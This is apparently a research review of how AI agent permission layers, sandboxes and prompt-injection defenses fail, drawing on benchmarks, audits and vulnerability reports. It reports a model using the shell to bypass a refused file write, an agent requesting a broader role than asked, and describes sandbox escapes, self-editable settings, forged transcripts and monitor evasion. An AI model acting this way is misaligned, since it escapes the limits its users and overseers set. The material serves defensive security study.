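The sandboxes that come with coding agents are simpler because they enforce general limits, such as a list of writable folders, regardless of a call's purpose. Li and colleagues found a sandbox in all five agents they surveyed: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT. A single attack success rate would be a poor measure of a sandbox, because the result depends on whether the attacker's goal lies within the sandbox's limits.

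### What the benchmarks measured

The FIDES, Progent and SEAgent papers all report tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and hides hostile instructions in the data that tools return.

| Design | Successful attacks, without and with the defense | Tasks completed, without and with the defense | Did the attackers adapt? |
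|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 152 and 0 | 84% and 50% | No |
| Progent | 39.9% and 1.0% | Reported as about equal | Yes, in three further tests |
| SEAgent | 39.1% and 0% | 73% and 68% of tool calls correct, on a different benchmark | No |

The task figures for FIDES are simple averages across the four settings when no attack was under way. FIDES and Progent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

FIDES's result of zero successful attacks depends on how the data was labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but people who deploy an agent don't know in advance where attacks will come from. The result therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not how often people would get the labels right. AgentDojo had counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers reviewed the outcomes by hand and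 concluded that in those cases either FIDES had blocked the action or its policy had permitted it.

In Progent's main result, where the attack success rate fell to 1.0 percent, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user. The solver could therefore detect expansions but did not prevent any. The fall came mainly from a language model that drafted good policies and was seldom fooled, which is useful but is not the guarantee that the solver was meant to provide. When the researchers kept the first policy unchanged, attackers succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. With human review the rate was zero, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would notice inappropriate permissions.

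The adaptive attacks on Progent targeted the drafting model directly. Two added text urging it to permit more tools, and the third used an automated system to search for effective wording. All three raised the attack success rate only slightly. This is stronger evidence than a fixed set of attacks would give, though another method might still work. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

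Ji and colleagues describe an attacker who knows SEAgent's design, but their large-scale tests used existing benchmark attacks that were not designed to defeat it. Anderson's warning about failed break-ins applies even more to these tests, because the attacks did not target SEAgent's weaknesses.

They also measured SEAgent's usefulness on API-Bank, not on AgentDojo. The average fell only slightly, but the share of correct calls dropped from 74 to 50 percent in tasks that used two tools. Their results don't show how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the rules would block. The number could be large, because SEAgent's rule against letting outside content lead to sensitive changes resembles the FIDES rule that stopped many legitimate tasks.

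### The reference monitor audit

A benchmark covers only the attacks its designers included. Li and colleagues instead assessed each type of defense against Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor.

| Defense | Cannot be bypassed | Cannot be altered | Can be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt, or marks around untrusted text | No | No | No |
| Training the model to prefer trusted instructions | Partly | No | No |
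| Hooks, information-flow control, limits on tools | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policy enforcement, host sandboxes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Prompt rules fail the first two requirements because the model may ignore them and injected text can override them. They fail the third because their effect depends on a neural network whose behavior nobody can fully inspect. Better wording doesn't solve any of these problems. Training partly meets the first requirement because it can make a model more likely to follow the right instructions.

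A check outside the model avoids these problems, but the "yes" in the first column applies only to the paths the check covers. The checks in the coding agents' file tools, for example, didn't stop writes through the shell.

Using a second model as the monitor creates another gap. Li and colleagues found that one such monitor received text the agent had written, so the agent could influence the monitor's decision. The same concern applies to the model that judges intent in AgentKernel and to Progent's drafting model when nobody reviews its changes.

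The last column uses a looser standard than Anderson's. Li and colleagues ask whether someone can check the policy in advance, while Anderson's requirement covered the whole mechanism. An ordinary host sandbox fails his requirement because its mechanism includes a kernel far too large to analyze completely.

### Lost tasks, policy work and permitted harm

FIDES has the clearest record of what strict checks cost.

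| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables let the agent complete many tasks that label checks alone would have blocked, except in travel. Most travel tasks used tools that the policy allowed even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the variables added complications with little benefit.

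The lost tasks have two main causes. The first is model error: GPT-4o often confused the variables or read data it did not need. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o. Current models are much more capable than either, so they would probably lose fewer tasks to these errors. The second cause is the policy. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Those tasks would stay blocked even with a better model, unless someone loosened the policy or marked the file as trusted.

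CaMeL has similar drawbacks. Shi and colleagues note that it requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful. Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools, which makes it easier to adopt. Only 6 percent of its policy changes needed approval in the AgentDojo tests, so users would see far fewer prompts than if they had to approve every call.

Someone also has to produce the labels and policies. For SEAgent, a language model proposed labels for the tools and people corrected them. The AgentDojo tests alone involved 74 tools. In one set of API-Bank tests, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both after an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues point out that labeling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent such alarms, but it would also let an attacker's text through, because almost anyone can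 edit Wikipedia. SELinux policies became too permissive in a similar way. Progent shifts much of this work to a model, which has to derive the right policy from a request that may be vague.

Even a correct policy allows some harm. Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as a product page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this kind out of their AgentDojo tests, reasoning that a person could be misled in the same way. FIDES can ensure that a summary goes to the right person, but a hostile email can still make the summary empty or misleading.

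Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, try to reduce this risk by hiding dangerous tools until the task requires them and a trusted step has authorized them. For example, an agent summarizing an email doesn't see the tool for sending one, and if it later needs that tool, the user might first have to confirm the recipient. In tests on their own benchmark, which included seven hosted models, this prevented injected text from triggering the hidden tools. The protection failed when injected text could forge the authorization.

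Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method can't stop an agent from misusing a tool after a legitimate authorization or passing bad arguments to an authorized tool. If a user confirms the right recipient, injected text could still lead the agent to attach the wrong file. Bernstein had made the same objection to least privilege in mail servers.

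## 2026: how deployed agent permission layers failed under test

CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and SEAgent were research designs. Most agent users in 2026 relied on simpler permission layers, and two research teams tested some of those layers. Pirch and colleagues published attacks on four open-source assistants in May, and Li and colleagues published experiments on three coding agents in October. Company data, user studies and vulnerability reports from the same period cover some failures that neither team tested.

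### Sixteen attacks on four assistants

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine and can work with files, the shell, email and messaging accounts. Its first code appeared in November 2025, and by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub. Users extend it with skills, packages of instructions that may include programs. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar assistants: IronClaw, which is designed mainly for security; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small codebase; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a container.

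Each assistant ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to the same clean state before every test. The attacks came from a person who was allowed to message the assistant or from a malicious skill. A monitor in the Linux kernel recorded what the assistant did, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the assistant's replies. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries.

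| Assistant | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's result to its focus on security and its smaller set of features, which left some attacks with nothing to target. Nanobot did equally well even though more of the attacks applied to it. But the researchers had turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default, so a default installation would probably do worse.

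Sandboxes made the clearest difference. Five of the attacks targeted the host machine or the assistant's own files. Nanobot stopped all five, IronClaw and NemoClaw stopped four each, and OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, stopped none. Small mistakes let attackers change IronClaw's configuration and read NemoClaw's built-in instructions.

Two attacks worked on all four assistants, none of which had any protection against them. In one, an attacker got the assistant to reveal a secret that another user had told it. In the other, the attacker made the assistant send a message to someone who had never contacted it. Keeping the users of a shared machine apart was one of the main goals of Multics in the 1960s.

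These tests used a single open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, so the researchers repeated them on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. With GPT-5.5, six attacks still succeeded against IronClaw, but only five of the 16 succeeded against OpenClaw. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model hardly affects many of the attacks, which fits the IronClaw results better than the OpenClaw ones. GPT-5.5 probably refused many of the requests to OpenClaw. A refusal is weaker protection than a permission check because a reworded request may succeed. The researchers mostly didn't try rewording theirs.

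### OpenClaw's published flaws

OpenClaw's public security record is also poor. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 security advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. The *Openclaw* page on the tracking site vuln.today lists 695 entries from the CVE catalog of software flaws, including one from the end of September. The counts overlap because one flaw can have both an advisory and a catalog entry.

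*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorts the reported problems into standard categories of software weakness. Of 521 instances, 184 (35 percent) concerned access control and 87 (17 percent) concerned injection, where untrusted content influences what the agent or its software does. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) classifies 470 advisories by the affected part of the system and the attacker's technique. It also describes the stages of an attack on OpenClaw, adapting five from a standard framework for break-ins and adding one that such frameworks lack, manipulation of the model's context.

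One recent entry closely matches Bishop's 1987 warning about environment variables. OpenClaw removed dangerous variables before running an approved program, but its list of them was incomplete, so an attacker who already had some access could make the program run other code.

These totals partly reflect the attention OpenClaw gets, since it is very popular and its flaws were recorded during the 2026 surge in reported flaws. The project has also repaired many of them. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical, and the developers fixed every one that needed action. But ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a report in The Register, notes that version 2.0's new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default.

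### A map of 116 mechanisms and thirteen experiments

Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, which they considered more tightly controlled. Li and colleagues studied three: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Of the 116 operating system mechanisms they looked for, 65 had no counterpart and 11 worked in essentially the same way. Another 26 existed but relied on the model to follow instructions or on a check that another route bypasses. The remaining 14 had changed meaning. For example, resuming a saved session restores its text but not the programs that were running.

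Only four of the 11 equivalents were protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and the host. The 65 missing mechanisms differ in importance, since they include a debugger as well as privilege rings and resource limits.

The researchers judged 84 of the 116 mechanisms by analyzing their documentation and design. They tested 25, chosen because documentation couldn't settle the verdict. The tests confirmed the analysis for 16, refined it for seven, and changed the verdict for two from missing to present but unreliable. These results support the overall findings, but the 25 were not a random sample, so the other verdicts could be wrong more often.

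Each experiment ran in a fresh container without internet access. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the model to test whether the harness would block an action on its own. Other runs used a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, usually five times for each agent and setting. Even five out of five is consistent with a true rate as low as 57 percent. No user was present during the runs, and the results apply to particular versions of the three products. The results show whether a boundary exists but don't measure how often an attacker would get past it.

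### Checks that covered only one path

Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in bypass mode, which turns off approval prompts, but its shell tool had no such limit. When the researchers asked a real model to write a file outside the folder, it used the shell to do so in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The model got around the check without an attacker, by using another available tool to finish its task.

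In bypass mode, a shell command could write to the same place in all three agents, but their ordinary modes may not be equally open. By default, Codex CLI runs commands in a kernel-enforced sandbox, and Claude Code asks the user for permission.

Network access had the same gap. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked whether addresses belonged to internal machines, but shell commands in both agents, and in Codex CLI, could still reach them. In tests with a real model, Codex CLI connected to an internal machine in all five runs and Gemini CLI did so in one. Claude Code never connected, but only because the model never attempted to.

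Janus's developers had run into this problem by 2003. They found that a program forbidden to open files could still create one by crashing. The problem is easier to find in agents because the shell is one of their standard tools.

### Files that programs outside the sandbox trusted

A sandbox can cover every tool and still leave a way out. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the limits on Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's coding tool Antigravity. The security company Pillar, where all three work, published the findings in July.

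In four of the seven cases, the agent wrote a file inside the project folder, as its sandbox allowed, and a program outside the sandbox later acted on it. Besides source code, project folders hold settings that tell an editor or its extensions what to run, and these programs often read the settings automatically. The editor and its extensions have the user's full authority, so an agent that can write their settings can get them to do things it isn't allowed to do itself.

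This is another case of the confused deputy, in which the agent corresponds to Tymshare's user and the editor to the compiler. The runC flaw of 2019 was similar, since a container could alter a program that the host later ran as root.

The other three cases had different causes. One sandbox blocked a list of known dangers and allowed everything else, which violates the principle of fail-safe defaults. Another product approved a command by its name without checking the command's options, much as Claude Code had once exempted ping. In the last case, several agents could reach Docker, a privileged background service that could perform actions that the sandbox blocked them from taking.

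Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven problems as fixed, and they received a bounty for one in Codex. The other two are in Antigravity. Google lowered its severity rating for both because an attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a malicious project. Google did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

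Pillar sells a product that watches for such handoffs, so it benefits if customers worry about them. But the fixes suggest that the other vendors took the reports seriously. Google's condition is weak protection, because developers routinely download and open other people's projects.

Sandboxes can also fail to contain network traffic. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that an approved server could relay data out of a sandbox made by Vercel. The company was still looking for a fix in October, though the researchers knew of no attacks.

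### Settings and records that the agent could rewrite

Anderson required that a reference monitor be safe from the programs it governs. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents could write to their own settings files in bypass mode, and that Gemini CLI could also do so in the mode that automatically accepts edits. They did not test whether the agents then obeyed the changed settings. In Pirch and colleagues' tests, attackers turned off security measures in the configurations of OpenClaw and IronClaw and also altered OpenClaw's program code.

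Coding agents keep a transcript of each session as a log and use it to resume work. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Li and colleagues then added a forged record to saved sessions. When the record was in the right format, all three agents loaded it on resuming as though the user had written it, in eight of eight runs each. Li and colleagues don't consider this an exploit by itself, because it requires write access to the user's files. However, an agent misled by a web page may already have that access.

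The memory files where agents saved notes had a similar weakness. Text that an agent wrote there became part of its instructions in the next session. Deleting the file left a copy of the text in the transcript.

Attackers also deleted entries from the logs of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. Only Nanobot prevented this. The Air Force testers had likewise hidden their changes on Multics. A separate log that the agent can't reach would help, but few people seem to keep one. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that only 20 percent logged or audited what their agents did.

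### Sub-agents and authority that outlasts its purpose

Coding agents can start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. Li and colleagues found that in all 45 runs, across the three products and their permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. Unix child processes inherit authority in the same way. But a sub-agent that only needs to read web pages could start with very few rights, like OpenSSH's unprivileged worker.

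Sub-agents also send reports back to the parent. In Codex CLI, a sub-agent could label its report as coming from another sender, and nothing distinguished the false label from a real one. Claude Code and Gemini CLI prevented this.

Revoking authority was also unreliable. When Claude Code stopped a background task, it reported success while the process kept running. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and only Codex CLI stopped the task reliably. A user could believe that a task had ended when it still had access to their files. Sendmail's developers had a similar problem when setuid() returned a misleading success code.

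Trail of Bits found related flaws in OpenClaw. Permissions did not always carry over correctly when a request passed through several steps, and a long-running task could keep access after someone revoked it.

### Check-to-use races

An agent may read a file and, several minutes later, write a new version based on the old contents. Li and colleagues edited the file between the read and the write. When a script issued the tool calls, shell writes overwrote the newer edit in all three agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), and so did the built-in file tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Claude Code's file tool detected the change and blocked the write.

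With a real model, the newer edit survived in all 99 valid runs because the model either reread the file or only added to the end. This behavior makes accidental overwrites less likely. But Bishop and Dilger's work on file races implies that rereading only shortens the time between reading and writing, and an attacker may still be able to act during it.

OpenClaw has had at least one classic race condition. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, versions before 2026.3.31 checked a file's path and then read the file in a separate step. An attacker could use the gap to read files outside the sandbox. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53838* (2026) puts a less obvious flaw in the same class. A device the user had connected to OpenClaw could reconnect with broader authority than the user had approved. US government assessments, made soon after each entry appeared,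 recorded no exploitation of either flaw. The Trail of Bits audit also found cases where OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on another.

Researchers have paid little attention to flaws that arise when something changes between an agent's check and its action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, places only two papers in this category. One found exploitable races in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after the agent has decided where to click. The other, *Mind the Gap* (2025), used 66 test tasks, and its combined defenses reduced the share of runs containing such a flaw from 12 to 8 percent. One defense merges the check and the action into a single tool, which resembles Watson's advice that system-call wrappers work from one copy of the arguments.

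### Permissions broader than the task

Claude Code's usage data suggest that agent permissions have grown too broad, as one would expect from the history of Linux capabilities and SELinux. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules named an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter can run any program, so such a rule allows nearly everything.

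Anthropic reports that 43 percent of users had interpreter rules and 5 percent had rules that allow any command, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. It also reports that 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Users choose broad permission rules for reasons similar to those Linux developers had for choosing CAP_SYS_ADMIN. It is hard to list in advance every command a programming task will need, and a broad rule saves the user from being interrupted each time the list falls short. Claude Code's newer auto mode, in which a model, rather than the user, reviews actions, ignores the broadest rules while it is on.

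Agents also take more authority than they need when they have a choice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges in more than 30 percent of cases. In an incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked the action.

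People also grant too many permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed. It adds that excess permissions usually persist because the people and programs that hold them never use most of them. An agent that tries one tool after another until something works is more likely to use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training models to use higher privileges only as a last resort, which could make such use rarer but would not enforce a limit.

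### Approval as a habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and the company's later report gives 97 percent. These rates don't prove that people stopped reading the prompts, because most of the requests were probably safe. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests.

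Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one of the permission prompts displayed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This difference is consistent with habituation, but testers who saw many prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

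The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default, and it reports that auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Users protecting their own work may well block more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, but even at three times that rate they would still approve most of them.

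Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files. Of the 203 respondents, 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were nearly as likely to do this as the others (61 percent compared with 67 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant.

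Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 percent) than those who did not (43 percent). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed the survey too quickly. Even so, the pattern differs from the Android studies, where many people did not understand the permissions. Software developers generally know what a destructive command can do, and many still don't review actions closely.

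Users cannot always catch a harmful action by reading the prompt closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the actions ran automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files; a few reports involved both problems. A prompt that shows only a script's name gives the user no more information than the harness has about what the script will do.

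For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, which is what a "don't ask again" button does.

Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, rules the participants wrote blocked fewer unwanted actions than approving each action or having a model do the review. In most cases of overreach, a person had explicitly approved the action.

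### Expected failures with little evidence so far

Given the history of kernel vulnerabilities, one might have expected agents to escape through the kernel they share with the host. Neither research team tried this, and the July disclosures did not depend on it, perhaps only because easier routes were available. As vendors close those routes, kernel flaws could matter more, particularly with agents that are good at finding them.

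There is also little evidence on whether splitting an agent would protect it in everyday use. None of the seven products kept untrusted material away from the model that chose the actions. FIDES and similar designs reduced attacks in benchmarks, but nobody has yet compared a split agent with an ordinary one over months of real work. The history of OpenSSH allows that kind of comparison for login servers.

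The largest gap is that neither research team measured how often failures harmed users. Both tested only whether failures were possible. Anthropic has published something closer to such a measure, using a model to grade harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But the sample included only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data, so it can't show how common such harm is among all users.

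## 2025 to 2026: where the comparison fails for an adversary that uses language

Most of the failures that testers found in agents in 2026 had counterparts in older systems, and many had known repairs. But designers built operating systems to contain programs, which can't persuade a kernel to grant a request. An attacker who writes to an agent only has to find words that the model will act on. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this difference limits what agent designers can learn from older systems.

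Some of the proposed differences defeat a boundary, allowing actions that the rules forbid. Others leave the boundary intact but make it hard to decide what the rules should be. Suppose an agent may not email strangers. If a model enforces that rule, injected text may cause it to make an exception. No text can change the result if ordinary code enforces the rule, but someone still has to decide who counts as a stranger.

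### No equivalent of non-executable memory

A processor can block the execution of memory marked as data, whatever that memory contains, but language models have no similar mechanism. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. In the post's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model processes the recruiter's request and the candidate's hidden sentence in the same way, as text from which to predict the next token.

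David C objects that filters, special training and marks around untrusted text all add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one. He thinks it very possible that programmers will never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. SQL injection became rare only after about a decade of break-ins, even though a complete fix was available, and he fears a similar wave as companies add models to most of their software.

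He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that no one can repair a model the way Tymshare could have repaired its compiler, so developers should limit what a confused model can do. They should assume that an attacker may get direct use of every tool the model can call. If they can't accept that risk, they may have to do the job without a model.

The best reply is that computers did not begin by separating code from data either. As Pirch and colleagues note, all major computer architectures keep both in the same memory, and designers added the protective marks to limit the damage. Operating systems have also coped with documents that are programs, such as PostScript files. Janus restricted what Ghostscript could do after reading any PostScript file, without trying to tell harmful files from harmless ones.

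This reply shows that mixing instructions with data need not be fatal if something outside the interpreter sets the limits. But Pirch and colleagues call the problem harder for models than for processors and do not count prompt-injection defenses as a robust boundary. They recommend labelling untrusted data and checking tool calls outside the model, as CaMeL does. The lack of separation therefore defeats any boundary the model is supposed to maintain, but not a sandbox around it.

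### What a 1 percent miss rate means

A kernel that checks permission bits gives the same answer every time. A model that checks requests is wrong at some rate. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests. If an attacker makes 100 tries and each has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

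or about 63 percent. The attacker has an even chance after 69 tries and a better than 99 percent chance after 500. Actual miss rates can be higher. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode failed to block 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Attackers had not designed those commands to get past it, but at that rate six independent tries would give an even chance.

The calculation assumes that every try is independent and has the same odds, so it can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. A model may refuse the same text 100 times out of 100, so an attacker who only repeats it could do much worse than 63 percent. But an adaptive attacker looks at which attempts came closest, changes the wording and tries again, so later tries have better odds. Once a text works, it may also work on other agents that use the same model and defense. The 1 percent is also an average over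 the requests chosen for a test, and an attacker can choose others.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attackers gain by adapting to a defense. It tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. The defenses ranged from extra wording in the prompt to extra training of the model. The researchers attacked each one with methods tuned to it, including automated searches that scored each attempt and used the score to produce the next. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported success rates near zero.

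Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to test whether a defense could fail, not how many resources it would take to defeat. Attackers with less money or patience may do worse. Their result also provides little evidence about a rule in ordinary code that blocks a tool call regardless of the text that led to it.

Ordinary security also relies on chance, since anyone might guess a password or a key, but the odds are very different. A defense's strength depends on how small an attacker's odds are and whether searching improves them. The trap door that the Air Force testers hid in Multics opened only for a 72-bit key. One hundred random guesses would have had about 2 chances in 10²⁰ of opening it, and a wrong guess would not have shown how close it was. Nasr and colleagues similarly point out that cryptography can be secure because breaking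 it would take more computation than anyone has, whereas a defense that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day offers no such security.

Defenders can also limit the number of tries, as login systems do when they lock an account. David C recommends recording failed tool calls and responding to them, since attackers will probably need several attempts to refine their text. This should catch careless attackers, but others can buy the same agent, practice on it in private and send the victim only the finished text. Karger and Schell similarly debugged their attacks on a different Multics machine so that failures would not give them away.

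Researchers disagree about how attackers find such texts. Christodorescu and colleagues stress that models represent language as continuous quantities, which lets attackers use mathematical optimization to find harmful inputs that look harmless. Nasr and colleagues consider these methods still unreliable and recommend searching in ordinary text, adding that skilled people often do better than automated attacks. If so, attacking agents depends more on persuasive writing than on the technical knowledge the Multics testers needed, and many more people can write persuasively.

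Christodorescu and colleagues propose correcting the model with facts from outside it. Their example is SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. An attacker who can influence what the assistant hears may have no control over those records.

### Models that judge other models

A model used as a monitor reads text written by the party it judges, so an attacker who can influence that party may also be able to influence the verdict. Adding a second monitor helps less than multiplication suggests. If two monitors each miss 1 percent of attacks and their errors are independent, both will miss only

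0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one attack in 10,000. If the same texts fool both, they will still miss one in 100. The true figure probably lies in between, and it is likely to be closer to one in 100 when both monitors use the same underlying model.

Li and colleagues tested how the monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI handle technical faults. They replaced the monitoring model's reply with one of five failures, such as an empty message or a dropped connection. Both products blocked the action under all five failures, though only after one to three minutes of retrying. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

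The monitors also rarely obstructed harmless work. Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30 harmless actions in the test, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. But Codex CLI's monitor read the agent's justification for each action, and Codex CLI saved the verdict in a file that the agent could change. Li and colleagues tested what happens when a monitor breaks down, but they did not search for text that an attacker could use to deceive either monitor into approving something harmful.

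Model-based monitors are still worth having. Anthropic's monitor blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers refused. Monitors work best when added to a fixed limit, because if a model's judgment is the only barrier, an attacker can get past it with the right words.

### A policy for each request

Even a perfect enforcement mechanism needs rules to enforce. For Christodorescu and colleagues' browser agent, the right rules depend on the request, which is to comment on GitLab issue 745, so they can't be written until the request is made. Nor can anyone check the rules against the agent's code, the way the Stowaway researchers did for Android apps, because the agent has no fixed program to examine.

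The problem gets worse when the user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The system could clear the agent's context (everything the model has been given so far) and derive a new policy from the new request alone. That is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. The system could instead keep the context and adjust the existing policy, but the context now includes the text of the issue, which a stranger may have written to influence the adjustment.

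Christodorescu and colleagues recommend writing policies in a formal language so that software can compute how each change affects the agent's total authority. Progent's solver does something like this. It can detect when a change expands the agent's authority, but it can't determine whether the user wants the expansion.

The Unix shell offers a partial answer by treating a user's choice of an output file as permission to write to it. The number 745 identifies an issue just as clearly, so a harness could turn it into permission to access only that issue, much like one of Hardy's capabilities. A request to "deal with anything urgent" doesn't name a specific issue, so the harness can't derive a permission from it in the same way.

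The difficulty therefore depends on how vague the request is. A vague request leads whoever writes the policy to grant broad permissions, though it doesn't weaken the mechanism that enforces the policy.

### Instructions the user wants followed

An agent that never acted on anything it read would be safe from prompt injection but not very useful. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarizing issue 745, sees that the issue depends on another, and decides to summarize both. The user didn't ask for the second summary but would probably welcome it. Tool descriptions and skill packages also change what an agent does, and people install them for that purpose.

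In their view, a helpful change of plan differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far the change goes. The wording may not distinguish them. "Close this issue once you have read it" could be a project's normal procedure or a stranger's attempt to hide a bug report. Even a perfect detector of instructions would therefore not identify which instructions were attacks.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to dynamic code loading, in which a running program loads new code. Web browsers do this on nearly every page. A website can list the sources its pages may load scripts from and have the browser check that a script has not changed since the developer approved it. Browsers also restrict which pages' data a script may read and can isolate content from other sites in a separate frame.

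These protections rely on two things that agents lack. A script usually comes from an explicit web address, but the source of an instruction in a model's context is hard to establish. A browser can also run a script with less authority than the rest of the page. The nearest substitute within a single model's context is training the model to give some instructions less weight, which only sometimes works. In addition, a website's owner decides which outside scripts to include, while an agent is supposed to discover useful instructions as it works.

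Reviewing instructions in advance is also less informative. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the tools when it runs. The same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and the other text in the context, so a reviewer who has read the whole skill still doesn't know what an agent will do with it.

Browsers nevertheless show that a system can run strangers' instructions without giving them the user's authority. David C cites a simple version of this idea from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Multics did much the same when it computed an effective ring. A harness could apply the rule without interpreting any text, because it tracks which tool returned each document.

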